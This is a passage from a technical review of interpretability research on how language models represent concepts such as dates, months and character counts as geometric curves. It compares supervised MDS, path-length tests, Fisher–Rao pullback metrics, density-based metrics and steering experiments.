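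To compare shapes, Tiblias and colleagues repeat this for seven label distances, which correspond to a line, a semicircle, versions of both on a logarithmic scale, two kinds of circle, and clusters that are all equally far apart. They score each shape by *S*, the square of the normalised stress defined earlier, so lower values are better. Here *S* compares the projected distances ‖*W*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖ with the label distances, on activations that they did not use for fitting.

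Tiblias and colleagues applied SMDS to questions about time. Each prompt describes three people and asks which one fits a condition. For example, one prompt gives the dates on which three people took a bus and asks who took it first. Their main models were three small language models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B. They also tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the best shape and the range of *S* across these five models, converted from the logarithms they report.

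| Concept and question | Best shape | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Date: who was first? | Circle | 0.04–0.08 |
| Date: who did it in a given season? | Clusters | 0.0002–0.002 |
| Duration: whose event ends first? | Logarithmic line | 0.03–0.06 |
| Frequency: who does it most often? | Logarithmic line | 0.02 |
| Year of a historical event: who is oldest? | Semicircle | 0.07–0.14 |
| Time of day: who did it last? | Circle (semicircle in Gemma) | 0.23–0.32 |

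The shapes are mostly similar across models and mostly match common sense, but they also depend on the question. At the end of the prompt, the same dates form a circle if the question is about order and clusters if it is about seasons. There may therefore be no single distance between two dates in a model, since the distance can depend on the task, the layer and the position in the text.

Even the best shape can fit poorly. Placing dates at random around a circle gives an *S* of about 0.38, and Tiblias and colleagues got similar values, 0.37 to 0.45, in a control with shuffled date labels. The real dates fit far better than this, but times of day fit only slightly better. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle for times of day at the words that state the time, but not at the end of the prompt, perhaps because each of these prompts also gives the current time.

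The logarithmic lines also call for caution because the durations and frequencies in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent compression could be an artefact of this spacing.

### What a fitted projection can hide

*S* often differs only slightly between shapes. For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, it averaged 0.104 for the circle and 0.117 for the semicircle over 500 resamples of the data, even though the circle puts 31 December next to 1 January and the semicircle puts them as far apart as possible.

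The likely explanation is that SMDS fits a new projection for each shape. Suppose the activations for a value *z* between 0 and 1 are (*z*, 10*z*²). The speed along this curve rises from 1 to about 20, so equal steps in *z* cover very different distances along it. But projecting onto the first coordinate spaces the values evenly, so *S* for a straight line is zero. Projecting onto the second coordinate and dividing by 10 fits the distance |*z*² − *z*′²| perfectly too, even though it contradicts the straight-line distance |*z* − *z*′|.

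If Modell and colleagues are right that curves bend so that later layers can read many functions of a concept, this problem should be common. A low *S* shows that a linear operation can extract a given geometry from the activations, which is useful to know because later layers can use such an operation too. But it does not show that distances in activation space follow the same geometry. The path-length test addresses this more directly, because it keeps the original lengths in whatever subspace the researcher has isolated.

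The results for historical events do not conflict with the logarithmic spacing of years in GPT-2, because they come from different models and prompts, and because the list of shapes did not include a scale that stretches recent years. The logarithmic shapes on the list stretch the low end of the range, which would be the early years if labels increase with time.

SMDS also puts distances at a disadvantage if no flat space can reproduce them. One of the two circular distances is the chord, which two dimensions can reproduce exactly. The other is the number of steps the short way round, which no flat space can reproduce, as the seven weekdays showed. For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, the chord scored 0.104 and the number of steps scored 0.110. Both distances describe an evenly spaced ring, so the chord's slight advantage is only weak evidence about the model.

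The same applies to an experiment with cities, in which the prompts asked who lives closest to a given person. Tiblias and colleagues compared a flat map, a cylinder, straight-line distances through a sphere and great-circle distances over its surface. The straight-line distances fitted best in all three models, with *S* = 0.10 in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.12 for great-circle distances and 0.15 for the flat map. The improvement over the flat map is evidence that the activations contain information about the Earth's curvature, but the improvement over great-circle distances doesn't show that the model measures distances through the Earth.

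SMDS cannot rank shapes for concepts with only two values. When the concept was whether a month is warm or cold, six of the seven shapes had identical scores, because any two groups can be the right distance apart. The exception was the ordinary circle, which puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point.

A good fit also doesn't mean that a model uses the geometry well. Qwen had the lowest *S* for dates, 0.04, but answered only 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing among the three people. Llama 3.2 3B answered 81% correctly with an *S* of 0.08. Better fits went with higher accuracy among the three Llama models, but not across the three main models. Adding noise to a two-dimensional subspace that SMDS found lowered Llama's accuracy, while similar noise in small random subspaces had no detectable effect. This suggests that the model uses information in that subspace,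 but not that the spacing matters.

### Comparison with unsupervised methods

Tiblias and colleagues compared pictures from SMDS with those from PCA and two linear methods that use labels. The dates formed a clear circle only in the SMDS pictures, but the comparison favours SMDS because they gave it a circle as its target. They left out nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP because of the computation they require, so the study does not show whether those methods would have found the circle without being given one.

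| | Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP | Path-length test | SMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Not needed | Needed to test the distances | Needed to fit the projection and test it |
| Proposed distance | Not needed | Needed | Needed, usually with several rivals |
| What it compares or preserves | Isomap: lengths along the manifold. t-SNE and UMAP: mainly neighbourhoods | Lengths along the curve and concept distances | Chords in a fitted projection and concept distances |
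| Main ways to fail | False links, noise, uneven sampling, distortion in the layout | False links, pruning guided by labels, a distance chosen after seeing the data | A different projection for each shape, or a list that lacks the right shape |

The path-length test needs the fewest assumptions about how a later layer uses the activations but, like Isomap, it is vulnerable to false links. SMDS is less sensitive to them and can handle hundreds of noisy activations per concept without a neighbour graph. A researcher who has labels could use SMDS to find a promising subspace, then measure path lengths on average activations in that subspace. The path lengths should be calculated from the activations' own coordinates in the subspace, not from SMDS's rescaled coordinates.

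### The character-count curve

Labels are of little use if the researcher has the wrong concept in mind. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it must compute how many characters the current line already contains.

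The researchers first trained probes for quantities they had chosen themselves. They made little progress, and later realised that the model does not represent these quantities cleanly. They then examined a learned dictionary of features, similar to the one in a sparse autoencoder, and found ten features that were each active over a range of character counts. This suggested that character count was the right label.

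To see the curve, they wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations after the second layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. In the first three components the curve looks roughly like a helix, and in the next three it twists in a more complex way.

A linear probe can predict the count from individual activations with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this isn't evidence that the counts lie on a straight line. The probe only needs the count to increase steadily along one direction, which is possible even if the curve bends through five other dimensions.

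Each successive feature of the ten is active over a wider range of character counts, so the features are less precise at higher counts. This would fit a curve that covers less distance per character as the line gets longer, much as GPT-2's curve covers less distance per year early in the century. Path lengths between the 150 averages would test this directly, since the widths of the ranges are not distances.

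Straight-line distances between points on the curve can be misleading. Neighbouring counts have similar activations. As the difference between two counts grows, the cosine similarity of their activations falls below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this *ringing* and reproduce it with a simple model. They start with 150 vectors arranged around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. Representing this pattern exactly takes many dimensions, and ringing appears when they keep only the five most important ones.

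We can work out an idealised version. If five dimensions receive equal weight, the cosine similarity of two points at an angle *d* is

$$\frac{1+2\cos d+2\cos 2d}{5}$$

The similarity between two points falls from 1 at 0° to 0 at 72°, reaches −0.25 at about 104°, and rises to 0.2 at 180°. Opposite points are therefore closer in a straight line than points 104° apart, although they are farther apart along the curve. For small *d* the similarity *g*(*d*²) is about 1 − *d*², so *g*′(0) = −1 and the curve has a constant speed of √2.

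With enough points, Isomap should recover the right distances along such a curve, since it adds up only short chords. It would show the loop as a ring without the ripples. The ripples matter for understanding how the model computes, because they determine which counts a linear operation can tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues also found that changing the activations within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change where Claude broke the line.

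### How the data could shape the curves

The similarity theorem of Whiteley and colleagues suggests that some of these shapes could come from the statistics of text. Suppose that the similarity between the contexts of two months depends only on how many months apart they are. January and February are then exactly as similar as June and July. If we factorise the table of similarities, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and each month's position is

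$$\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos z,\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin z,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos 2z,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin 2z,\ \dots\right)$$

up to a constant factor, where *z* is the month's angle around the year and the λs are eigenvalues. If λ₁ is the largest, the first two coordinates form a circle and the next two wind around twice as fast. A two-dimensional plot would show a plain ring, and a third dimension would add an up-and-down weave. This resembles what Modell and colleagues saw for months and weekdays in Mistral 7B.

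The squared speed along this loop is λ₁ + 4λ₂ + 9λ₃ and so on, up to the same constant factor. It does not depend on *z*, so the months are evenly spaced however many complete pairs of coordinates we keep. An evenly spaced loop could therefore arise without a special mechanism for measuring time, as long as each month relates to its neighbours in the same way in the text.

For an open range such as the years of a century, the full curve also has constant speed if similarity depends only on the number of years between two dates. But dropping components can make the speed uneven, particularly near the ends. The speed in the full activations would be uneven only if neighbouring years differed more in some periods than in others. The spacing in GPT-2 fits this if texts describe 1998 and 1999 more differently than 1900 and 1901, which seems plausible because people write about recent years in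 more detail. Researchers could test this without a language model by counting the words that appear near mentions of each year.

The derivation shows how text could produce such curves, but it doesn't prove that text does, because a language model does not literally factorise a table of similarities. Gurnee and colleagues instead explain the ripples as the best way to keep many counts distinguishable in a few dimensions. Both explanations predict the same sines and cosines, so the shape of a curve cannot distinguish them. Changing a concept's statistics in the training data might distinguish them, if the concept's spacing changes as a result.

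## Distances defined by the model's outputs

The length of a path in activation space includes every movement, even those that don't change the model's output. An alternative is to measure each movement by its effect on the output. This requires a distance between outputs and a way to convert it into a distance between activations.

### Metrics and pullbacks

A *Riemannian metric* is a rule for the length of a small step, and the rule can vary with place and direction. On a Mercator map, for example, one centimetre at 60° north represents half as many kilometres as one at the equator. We can write the rule as a matrix *G*(*h*) at each point *h*, so that a small step *v* has length √(*v*ᵀ*G*(*h*)*v*). If *G* is the identity matrix, this is ordinary length. The length of a path is the sum of its small steps. If we cut the path into *n* short steps *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ that start at the points *h*₁,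 …, *h*ₙ, its length is approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{v_i^\top G(h_i)\,v_i}$$

and the approximation becomes exact as the steps shrink to zero. A geodesic is a path that minimises this length.

The Mercator rule is also an example of a *pullback metric*, because it measures distances on paper by the corresponding distances on the globe. For a network, the activations play the role of the paper and the outputs play the role of the globe. Let *J* be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output probability changes with each activation coordinate. A small step *v* changes the output by about *Jv*. If *g* is the metric on outputs, the pullback metric on activations is

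$$G=J^\top g\,J$$

The usual choice for *g* is the *Fisher–Rao metric*, in which a small change *dp* has a squared length of Σ *dpᵢ*²/*pᵢ*. It gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. With two possible answers, raising the probability of one from 1% to 2% covers about four times the distance of raising it from 50% to 51%. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) calls this the natural metric because, up to a constant factor, it is the only one that stays the same when we summarise data without losing information about the distribution.

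Wurgaft and colleagues use the *Hellinger distance* instead:

$$d_H(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt p-\sqrt q\rVert$$

Since probabilities sum to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The Hellinger distance is proportional to the chord between two such points, and the Fisher–Rao distance is proportional to the arc. Over short steps, the Fisher–Rao distance is 2√2 (about 2.8) times the Hellinger distance. Path lengths measured by adding up short steps are therefore proportional, so a test for scaled isometry that uses them gives the same result with either distance.

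According to *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), a small step δ*h* changes the model's output by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of about ½δ*h*ᵀ*G*δ*h*, where *G* is the Fisher–Rao pullback. At the last layer, *G* is the probability-weighted covariance of the tokens' *unembedding vectors*, which the model multiplies with the final activation to get the tokens' scores. For an earlier layer, one pulls this covariance back through the layers in between, as *FishBack* (2026) does to steer a model from an intermediate layer.

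### Two steps of equal length

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where the logit *x* is equal to one coordinate of the activation. The pullback metric along this coordinate is *p*(1 − *p*), so the distance from *x* = *a* to *x* = *b* is

$$\int_a^b\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,dx=2\arctan(e^{b/2})-2\arctan(e^{a/2})$$

| Change in logit | Change in probability of "yes" | Length in activation space | Fisher–Rao length |
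|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 50% to 88.1% | 2 | 0.866 |
| 2 to 4 | 88.1% to 98.2% | 2 | 0.436 |
| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 2 | 0.170 |

In the distance defined by the model's outputs, the first step is about five times as long as the last, although both have length 2 in activation space. Increasing the logit beyond 6, by any amount, adds less than 0.1 to this distance.

No method that uses only the activations could detect this difference. If we doubled the output weights, so that the logit was twice the coordinate, the activations would stay the same, and so would the pictures from Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP. But the Fisher–Rao lengths of the first and last steps would change to 1.30 and 0.03.

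*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* points out that activations that are close in a straight line can produce very different outputs, and that distant ones can produce similar outputs. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves a limit on the first mismatch at the last layer. The Fisher–Rao distance between two outputs is at most a constant times the chord distance between the final activations. The constant is the largest factor by which the output weights can lengthen a vector, divided by √2. The second mismatch has no such limit, since two distant activations can have the same output.

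A test of whether the activation manifold preserves distances between outputs should compare those distances with lengths that do not depend on the output, such as summed chord lengths in activation space. A pullback metric cannot be used for this because it defines the length of a path in activation space as the length of the corresponding path in output space, so the two would match in any network.

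### Directions with zero length

The probabilities of seven weekdays sum to 1, so they can vary in at most six independent ways. At each point in a 4,096-dimensional activation space, there are therefore at least 4,090 independent directions that don't affect the probabilities to first order, and the pullback metric gives these directions zero length. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) studies such *degenerate* metrics in general. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) shows that for a classifier with *m* outputs and no narrower layer before the output, the metric measures change in *m* − 1 directions.

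A path can therefore have zero length even though the activation changes along it. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) calls this a *null curve*, and every point on it produces the same output. The distance between two activations on the same null curve is zero, however far apart they are in a straight line. This distance is useful if the researcher cares only about the chosen output, but it can hide information that the model uses for something else. For example, if the output is the next token, a direction that affects only later tokens has zero length.

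Because some directions have zero length, there are also many equally short paths between two points, and some may pass through activations that no prompt produces. Wurgaft and colleagues add a small multiple of ordinary length, *G* = *J*ᵀ*gJ* + ε*I*, so that every movement has nonzero length. The distances then depend on ε. At a logit of 6 in the example above, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.0025, so an ε of 0.01 would contribute four times as much to the squared length as the output does.

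### The choice of output and the cost of computing it

The metric depends on the layer, because each layer has a different map to the output. It also depends on the prompt, since the same change in an activation can alter the answer to one question but not to another. Finally, it depends on which outputs the researcher chooses to count. A change that only moves probability from "Monday" to "monday" has a positive length if the output is the full next-token distribution, but zero length if the output is a distribution over weekdays that ignores capitalisation.

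The standard method for computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass through the later layers for each output, which is manageable for seven weekdays but not for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Pulling back the last layer's metric instead takes one pass for each coordinate of the final activation. Finding the length of a known path only requires running the model at closely spaced points along it and adding up the distances between successive outputs.

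*Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) uses this shortcut to compare networks. It describes each input by its distances to a fixed set of other inputs, called *anchors*. These distances can match across two networks even when the activation spaces have different axes. Moschella and colleagues introduced such descriptions in 2023 using cosine similarity, which Yu and colleagues replace with the pullback length of the straight line between two activations.

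A straight line in activation space is not generally the shortest path under the pullback metric, so its length under that metric is an upper bound on the geodesic distance. Yu and colleagues used small autoencoders to compare the *energy* (half the integral of squared speed) of straight lines and optimised geodesics for 100 images from each of two datasets. The rank correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, so the two sets of energies were in nearly the same order, though not necessarily proportional. Unlike geodesic distances, straight-line lengths depend on the choice of coordinates, because a path that is straight in one coordinate system may be curved in another.

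The descriptions were good enough to match images between autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Yu and colleagues scored the matching with the *mean reciprocal rank*, which is 1 if the correct image always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. In one test, the score rose from 0.35 with five anchors to 0.84 with ten and 0.998 with fifty.

They then compared four pretrained vision models. These had no suitable shared output, so the researchers trained small networks, or *heads*, on top of the activations and pulled distances back from the heads. They tested whether they could use the distances to match individual images across models, and whether a classifier trained on one model's distances also worked on another's. The table shows averages over pairs of models for two datasets.

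| Distance to the anchors | Image matching, CIFAR-10 | Image matching, ImageNet | Classifier accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Classifier accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, no pullback | 0.129 | 0.221 | 0.907 | 0.549 |
| Ordinary distance between class logits | 0.047 | 0.412 | 0.955 | 0.501 |
| Fisher–Rao distance between class probabilities | 0.012 | 0.075 | 0.959 | 0.623 |
| Distance from a head trained to tell individual images apart | 0.387 | 0.566 | 0.915 | 0.479 |

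The Fisher–Rao distance gave the highest accuracy but the worst image matching. This is probably because a good classifier gives almost the same output for any two photographs of cats, so its distances identify the class but not the photograph. Yu and colleagues suggest a related cause, *neural collapse*, in which a well-trained network's activations for each class contract almost to a point. The head that had learned to distinguish individual images gave the best matching. The distances between the same activations differed greatly depending on the head, and there is no reason to call any one head's distances the true ones.

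The shortcut is still much slower than comparing activations directly. On photographs of birds, with 500 anchors, computing the descriptions took about 21 seconds with the logit distance and 0.2 seconds with cosine similarity.

### Which path is straight

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) study the last layer, where *softmax* turns token scores into probabilities. They show that each output distribution has two natural sets of coordinates. The *primal* coordinates are the activation λ. The *dual* coordinates are the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A line that is straight in one set of coordinates is generally curved in the other.

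To see the difference, suppose a model has only three possible tokens. In one context it gives "Paris" 81%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 18%, and in another it swaps the first two. There are at least three reasonable midpoints between these outputs:

| Path between the two outputs | "Paris" | "Berlin" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in activation space (primal) | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Shortest path under the Fisher–Rao metric | 37% | 37% | 26% |
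| Straight line in dual coordinates | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The primal path multiplies the two distributions, which gives more weight to tokens that are plausible in both contexts, while the dual path averages the distributions. Park and colleagues observed the same contrast in real models. Halfway along the primal path between "a black dog" and "a white dog", an image model gave a picture of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than at either end.

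This affects steering. A *linear probe* is a direction β that predicts a concept, such as whether the next word is in French, from the activation. The usual method adds a multiple of β to the activation. *Dual steering* adds it to the dual coordinates instead. In practice, Park and colleagues take small steps *v* in activation space that solve

$$(\mathrm{Cov}+\alpha I)\,v=\beta$$

where Cov is the covariance of the unembedding vectors. This avoids large steps in directions that would change the output a great deal.

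They prove that, among all activations with a given value on the probe, dual steering finds the one whose output has the smallest KL divergence from the original output, if such a minimum exists. If the concept also separates cleanly from everything else in the output, this minimises side effects. For instance, a change from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

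Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a language model from Google, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text. Ordinary and dual steering both produced the target concept, but ordinary steering often moved probability to unrelated tokens along the way. Dual steering preserved the rest of the distribution better on all three measures. In theory, dual steering should minimise one of these, the KL divergence, so the fact that it also better preserved the ranking of other tokens is more independent evidence. Ordinary steering also preserved the rest of the output well for several concepts when β was the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

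The results support using output distance to predict the side effects of a movement. Park and colleagues did not measure distances along concept curves, so their results do not show whether such curves are isometric to anything. They also studied only the last layer and left intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer, to future work.

The small term α*I* deals with the zero-length problem. If a model assigns almost all the probability to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains almost no information about the direction from "father" to "mother", and without α the equation may have no solution. Park and colleagues solve the equation with an iterative method that never builds the full covariance matrix. With 20 iterations in a 4,096-dimensional space, this takes roughly 200 times less computation than the direct method.

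### Metrics based on density

One can also define a metric from where the data fall, without using outputs. Diepeveen, Batzolis and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based pullback Riemannian geometry*, did this with a pullback through a map derived from the data density. In their two-dimensional example, the density is highest along the parabola *x*₁ = *x*₂²/9, and the map sends each point to

$$\left(4\left(x_1-\tfrac{x_2^2}{9}\right),\ \tfrac{x_2}{4}\right)$$

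The distance between two points is the ordinary distance between their images. Moving off the parabola adds much more distance than moving along it, so the shortest path from (1, −3) to (1, 3) follows the parabola instead of cutting across. The name refers to the *score*, the gradient of the log density, which gives nearly the same metric under certain conditions.

This construction gives an explicit formula for shortest paths, but it requires a density with a single peak, which excludes seven separate weekday clusters and an evenly populated ring. Diepeveen and colleagues left densities with several peaks to later work.

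Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Energy, Find the Path*, avoid this restriction by training an *energy-based model*, a neural network that assigns low energy to likely data points. This gives an estimate of the density *p*, up to a constant, from which they define

$$G(x)=(\alpha\,p(x)+\beta)^{-1}I$$

They choose α and β so that *G* is about *I* where data are common and 1,000*I* where they are rare. Lengths depend on the square root of *G*, so a step through an empty region counts as about 32 times its ordinary length. If the data lie on a semicircle of radius 1, the shortest path between its ends follows the arc, which has length 3.1, because the straight line across the empty middle has a density length of about 60, although its ordinary length is only 2.

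Bethune and colleagues tested the density metric on paths between pictures of cats and dogs in the compressed space of an image model. On a standard score for how closely generated images resemble real ones, where lower is better, paths under the metric scored 16.5 and straight lines scored 42.5. The researchers acknowledge that this tests whether each point on a path looks realistic, not whether the path has the correct shape.

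Density can also distort lengths along the data. In another experiment, Bethune and colleagues used images of rotated letters, most of them nearly upright. Along the shortest paths, the letters rotated faster near the upright position, especially under a second metric proportional to the energy itself. The same density distance therefore covered more degrees where images were common, so the metric did not preserve differences in angle.

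UMAP's rescaling and the density metric both depend on density, but they can distort distances in opposite directions. On the earlier curve with 90 activations in one half and 10 in the other, UMAP's assumption of uniform sampling makes the dense half nine times as long as the sparse one. Under the density metric, length is inversely proportional to the square root of density if β is negligible, so the sparse half is about three times as long as the dense one.

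Adding prompts can change distances under the density metric, as it can with UMAP, so the metric is safer for choosing a path than for measuring its length. Wurgaft and colleagues use it to explain why a path should stay on the activation curve, but they measure distances along the curve by adding up straight-line distances between closely spaced points.

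## Intervention experiments on activation geometry

Researchers can test whether a model uses a set of distances by steering the model and observing how its output changes. A correlation between two sets of distances does not show whether the model uses either one. Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B between concepts, both in straight lines and along the concept curve. They also compared distances along the curve with distances between outputs, which makes their study the most direct test of how activation distances relate to outputs.

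### Fitting the two curves

The prompts are short addition questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday. There are 49 about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters and 909 about ages. For each prompt, Wurgaft and colleagues record the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, along with the model's probabilities for the possible answers. They combine the probability of all other tokens into a single "other" category.

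1. They reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA and average the activations of all prompts that share an answer.
2. They pass a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through these averages. For letters and ages, they use the known order. For weekdays and months, they order the averages by their angle in the first two principal components.
3. They fit a second curve to the average outputs in the same way, after taking the square root of each probability, as in the Hellinger distance.
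4. They measure the distance between two points along each curve by cutting the stretch between them into 150 pieces and adding up the chords.
5. They calculate an isometry score, which is the Pearson correlation between the two tables of distances.

The averages depend on concept labels in all four tasks, and the order of the points also depends on these labels in two of the tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues did not run Isomap, t-SNE or UMAP, so their results describe a structure that such methods might recover but do not show whether they would.

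They applied classical MDS, Isomap's final step, to their tables of distances. The resulting plots for activations and outputs look alike, but this adds little evidence beyond the correlations, because classical MDS turns any open curve into a straight line and any evenly spaced loop into a circle.

### What the isometry score measures

The table shows how well two distances between activations correlate with distance along the output curve.

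| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Chord distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

A high correlation is often weak evidence of isometry, as the stretched interval showed earlier, but 0.999 is high enough to rule out a large trend in the ratio between the two distances. If that ratio rose steadily along the curve, it could be at most about 22% larger at one end than at the other. The score for months, by contrast, would allow the ratio to vary by a factor of more than two around the year.

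However, distance along a curve through ordered points depends mostly on the number of steps between them. Suppose the average activations for the 91 ages had no order, with each one equally far from every other, and the same were true of the outputs. A curve through the averages in order of age would still cover about the same distance each year within each space, so the two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly. Even if the ratio between the two step lengths varied randomly from year to year, with a standard deviation of half its mean, the correlation would be about 0.997.

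This is a realistic possibility for the outputs because Wurgaft and colleagues report that the model puts most of its probability on the correct answer, so the outputs for neighbouring answers may all be about equally far apart. A useful control would be to shuffle the averages, pass both curves through them in the same shuffled order, and measure how far the correlation falls.

The comparison with chord distance is also uneven, because Wurgaft and colleagues compare activation chords only with lengths along the output curve. Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, so the direct distance between two outputs stops growing once they barely overlap, while the length along the curve keeps growing. Chords might do better if compared with direct distances between outputs.

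Each space has only seven weekday averages. Wurgaft and colleagues added four interpolated points between each pair of days before calculating the correlation, but these points come from the fitted curve and contain no new data.

### Steering along the curve

In the first intervention, Wurgaft and colleagues choose two answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, and mark 50 points along a path between the average activations for those answers. They insert each point into the model in turn and run the rest of the computation. They repeat this for up to 50 pairs of answers, with 16 prompts for each pair.

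To score a path, they compare each output *p* with the nearest point *q* on the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$d_{BC}(p,q)=-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

The sum inside the logarithm measures the overlap between the two distributions and equals 1 if they are identical. The path's score is the total over the 50 points, and lower scores mean more natural outputs. Dividing the score by 50 and reversing the logarithm gives the typical overlap at a point.

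| Task | Score along the curve | Score along a straight line | Typical overlap, curve | Typical overlap, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

On average, the scores for straight lines are 2.8 times as high. Probability moves through the intermediate answers in order along the curve, but jumps between answers that are not neighbours along a straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, an unrelated token is sometimes more likely than any single answer. For weekdays and months, the typical overlap is high even for straight lines, probably because the output stays near one natural answer or another for most of the path.

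The score does not depend on the order or pace of the changes, so an intervention that left the output at "Tuesday" throughout would score very well. The ordered transitions are therefore important additional evidence, suggesting that the activation curve maps onto the output curve in the right order. Wurgaft and colleagues could use the same runs to test isometry by checking whether equal distances along the activation curve produce equal changes in output, but they do not report this.

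The comparison also favours the curve because the curve passes through the average activations for the intermediate answers. A path from age 36 to age 91 passes through 54 such averages, so most of its 50 points lie close to one, and it is unsurprising that the model gives natural outputs there. A stricter test would compare the smooth curve with straight segments joining consecutive averages, which would show whether the curve's shape between the averages matters. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) steers along such segments for temperatures and colours in layer 19 of the same model.

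Wurgaft and colleagues replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation when they steered along straight lines. When they steered along the curve, they changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation.

This difference should not affect weekdays or letters. The activations for 49 prompts can differ in at most 48 independent directions, so 64 components include every difference between them. The remainder is the same for all the prompts, so replacing it changes nothing. This doesn't hold for the 909 prompts about ages, where some of the gap between the curve and the straight line could come from the different replacements.

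### From outputs back to activations

In the second intervention, Wurgaft and colleagues work in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that produce it. They start from a straight line between two average activations and adjust ten control points until the model's outputs match the chosen path as closely as possible. The search can change only the first 32 principal components.

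They then measure how close the resulting path is to the activation curve, using

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert h_t-c_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert h_t-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h*ₜ is a point on the optimised path, *c*ₜ is the nearest point on the activation curve, and *h̄* is the average of the *h*ₜ.

| Task | Optimised path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
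| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For comparison, a straight line between the ends of a quarter circle has an *R*² of 0.74, and for a half circle the *R*² is 0. A path with an *R*² of 0.77 can therefore still leave a considerable gap between it and the curve. The improvement over the straight line is more convincing than the value itself, especially because the search started from a straight line.

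The score can also be too favourable, because Wurgaft and colleagues first discard all directions outside the small subspace that contains the activation curve, so movement in those directions is not penalised. Such movement is quite possible, because for weekdays at least 25 of the 32 directions have no effect on the output to first order.

For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty that kept the length of each activation vector close to values interpolated between the endpoints. This may have pushed the path away from the straight line, whose middle is usually closer to the origin. The weekday search had no such penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the weekday result. The low *R*² for ages may be partly due to using only ten control points for a path across dozens of ages.

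The result also depends on the choice of output path. Suppose the outputs for ages 20, 30 and 40 do not overlap. Under the Fisher–Rao metric, the route from 20 to 40 through 30 is then twice as long as the direct route, which passes through mixtures of "20" and "40". A search for the shortest output path would therefore skip the intermediate ages. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by requiring the outputs to follow a curve they fitted with labels. The approximate isometry they report is thus between two fitted curves, and does not extend to the shortest distances between outputs.

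### Surfaces learned from a prompt

Two further tasks involve surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned 25 ordinary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5 × 5 grid. They gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words in which each noun was a neighbour of the previous one on the grid. A model that infers the grid can predict which nouns may come next. They repeated the task with 81 nouns on a cylinder, and the model put over 80% of its probability on valid neighbours.

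The average activations for the grid lie on a roughly hemispherical sheet. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute some of this distortion to the random walk, which visits the middle of the grid more often than the edges. Distances along the activation surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output surface for both the grid and the cylinder. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlation was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder.

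The distances along these surfaces may not be geodesic. Wurgaft and colleagues draw a straight line between two points in the known coordinates of the grid, then measure the length of the corresponding path on the surface. Isomap would instead search for the shortest path. For example, a straight line in latitude and longitude between two places at 60° north on opposite sides of the Earth follows the parallel, which is 50% longer than the route over the pole. Using the same coordinates for both surfaces may also make their distances more similar.

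Steering along the surface moved the model's prediction along a single row or column of the grid. This is good evidence that the model represents two separate coordinates, but it does not show how far apart the grid points are.

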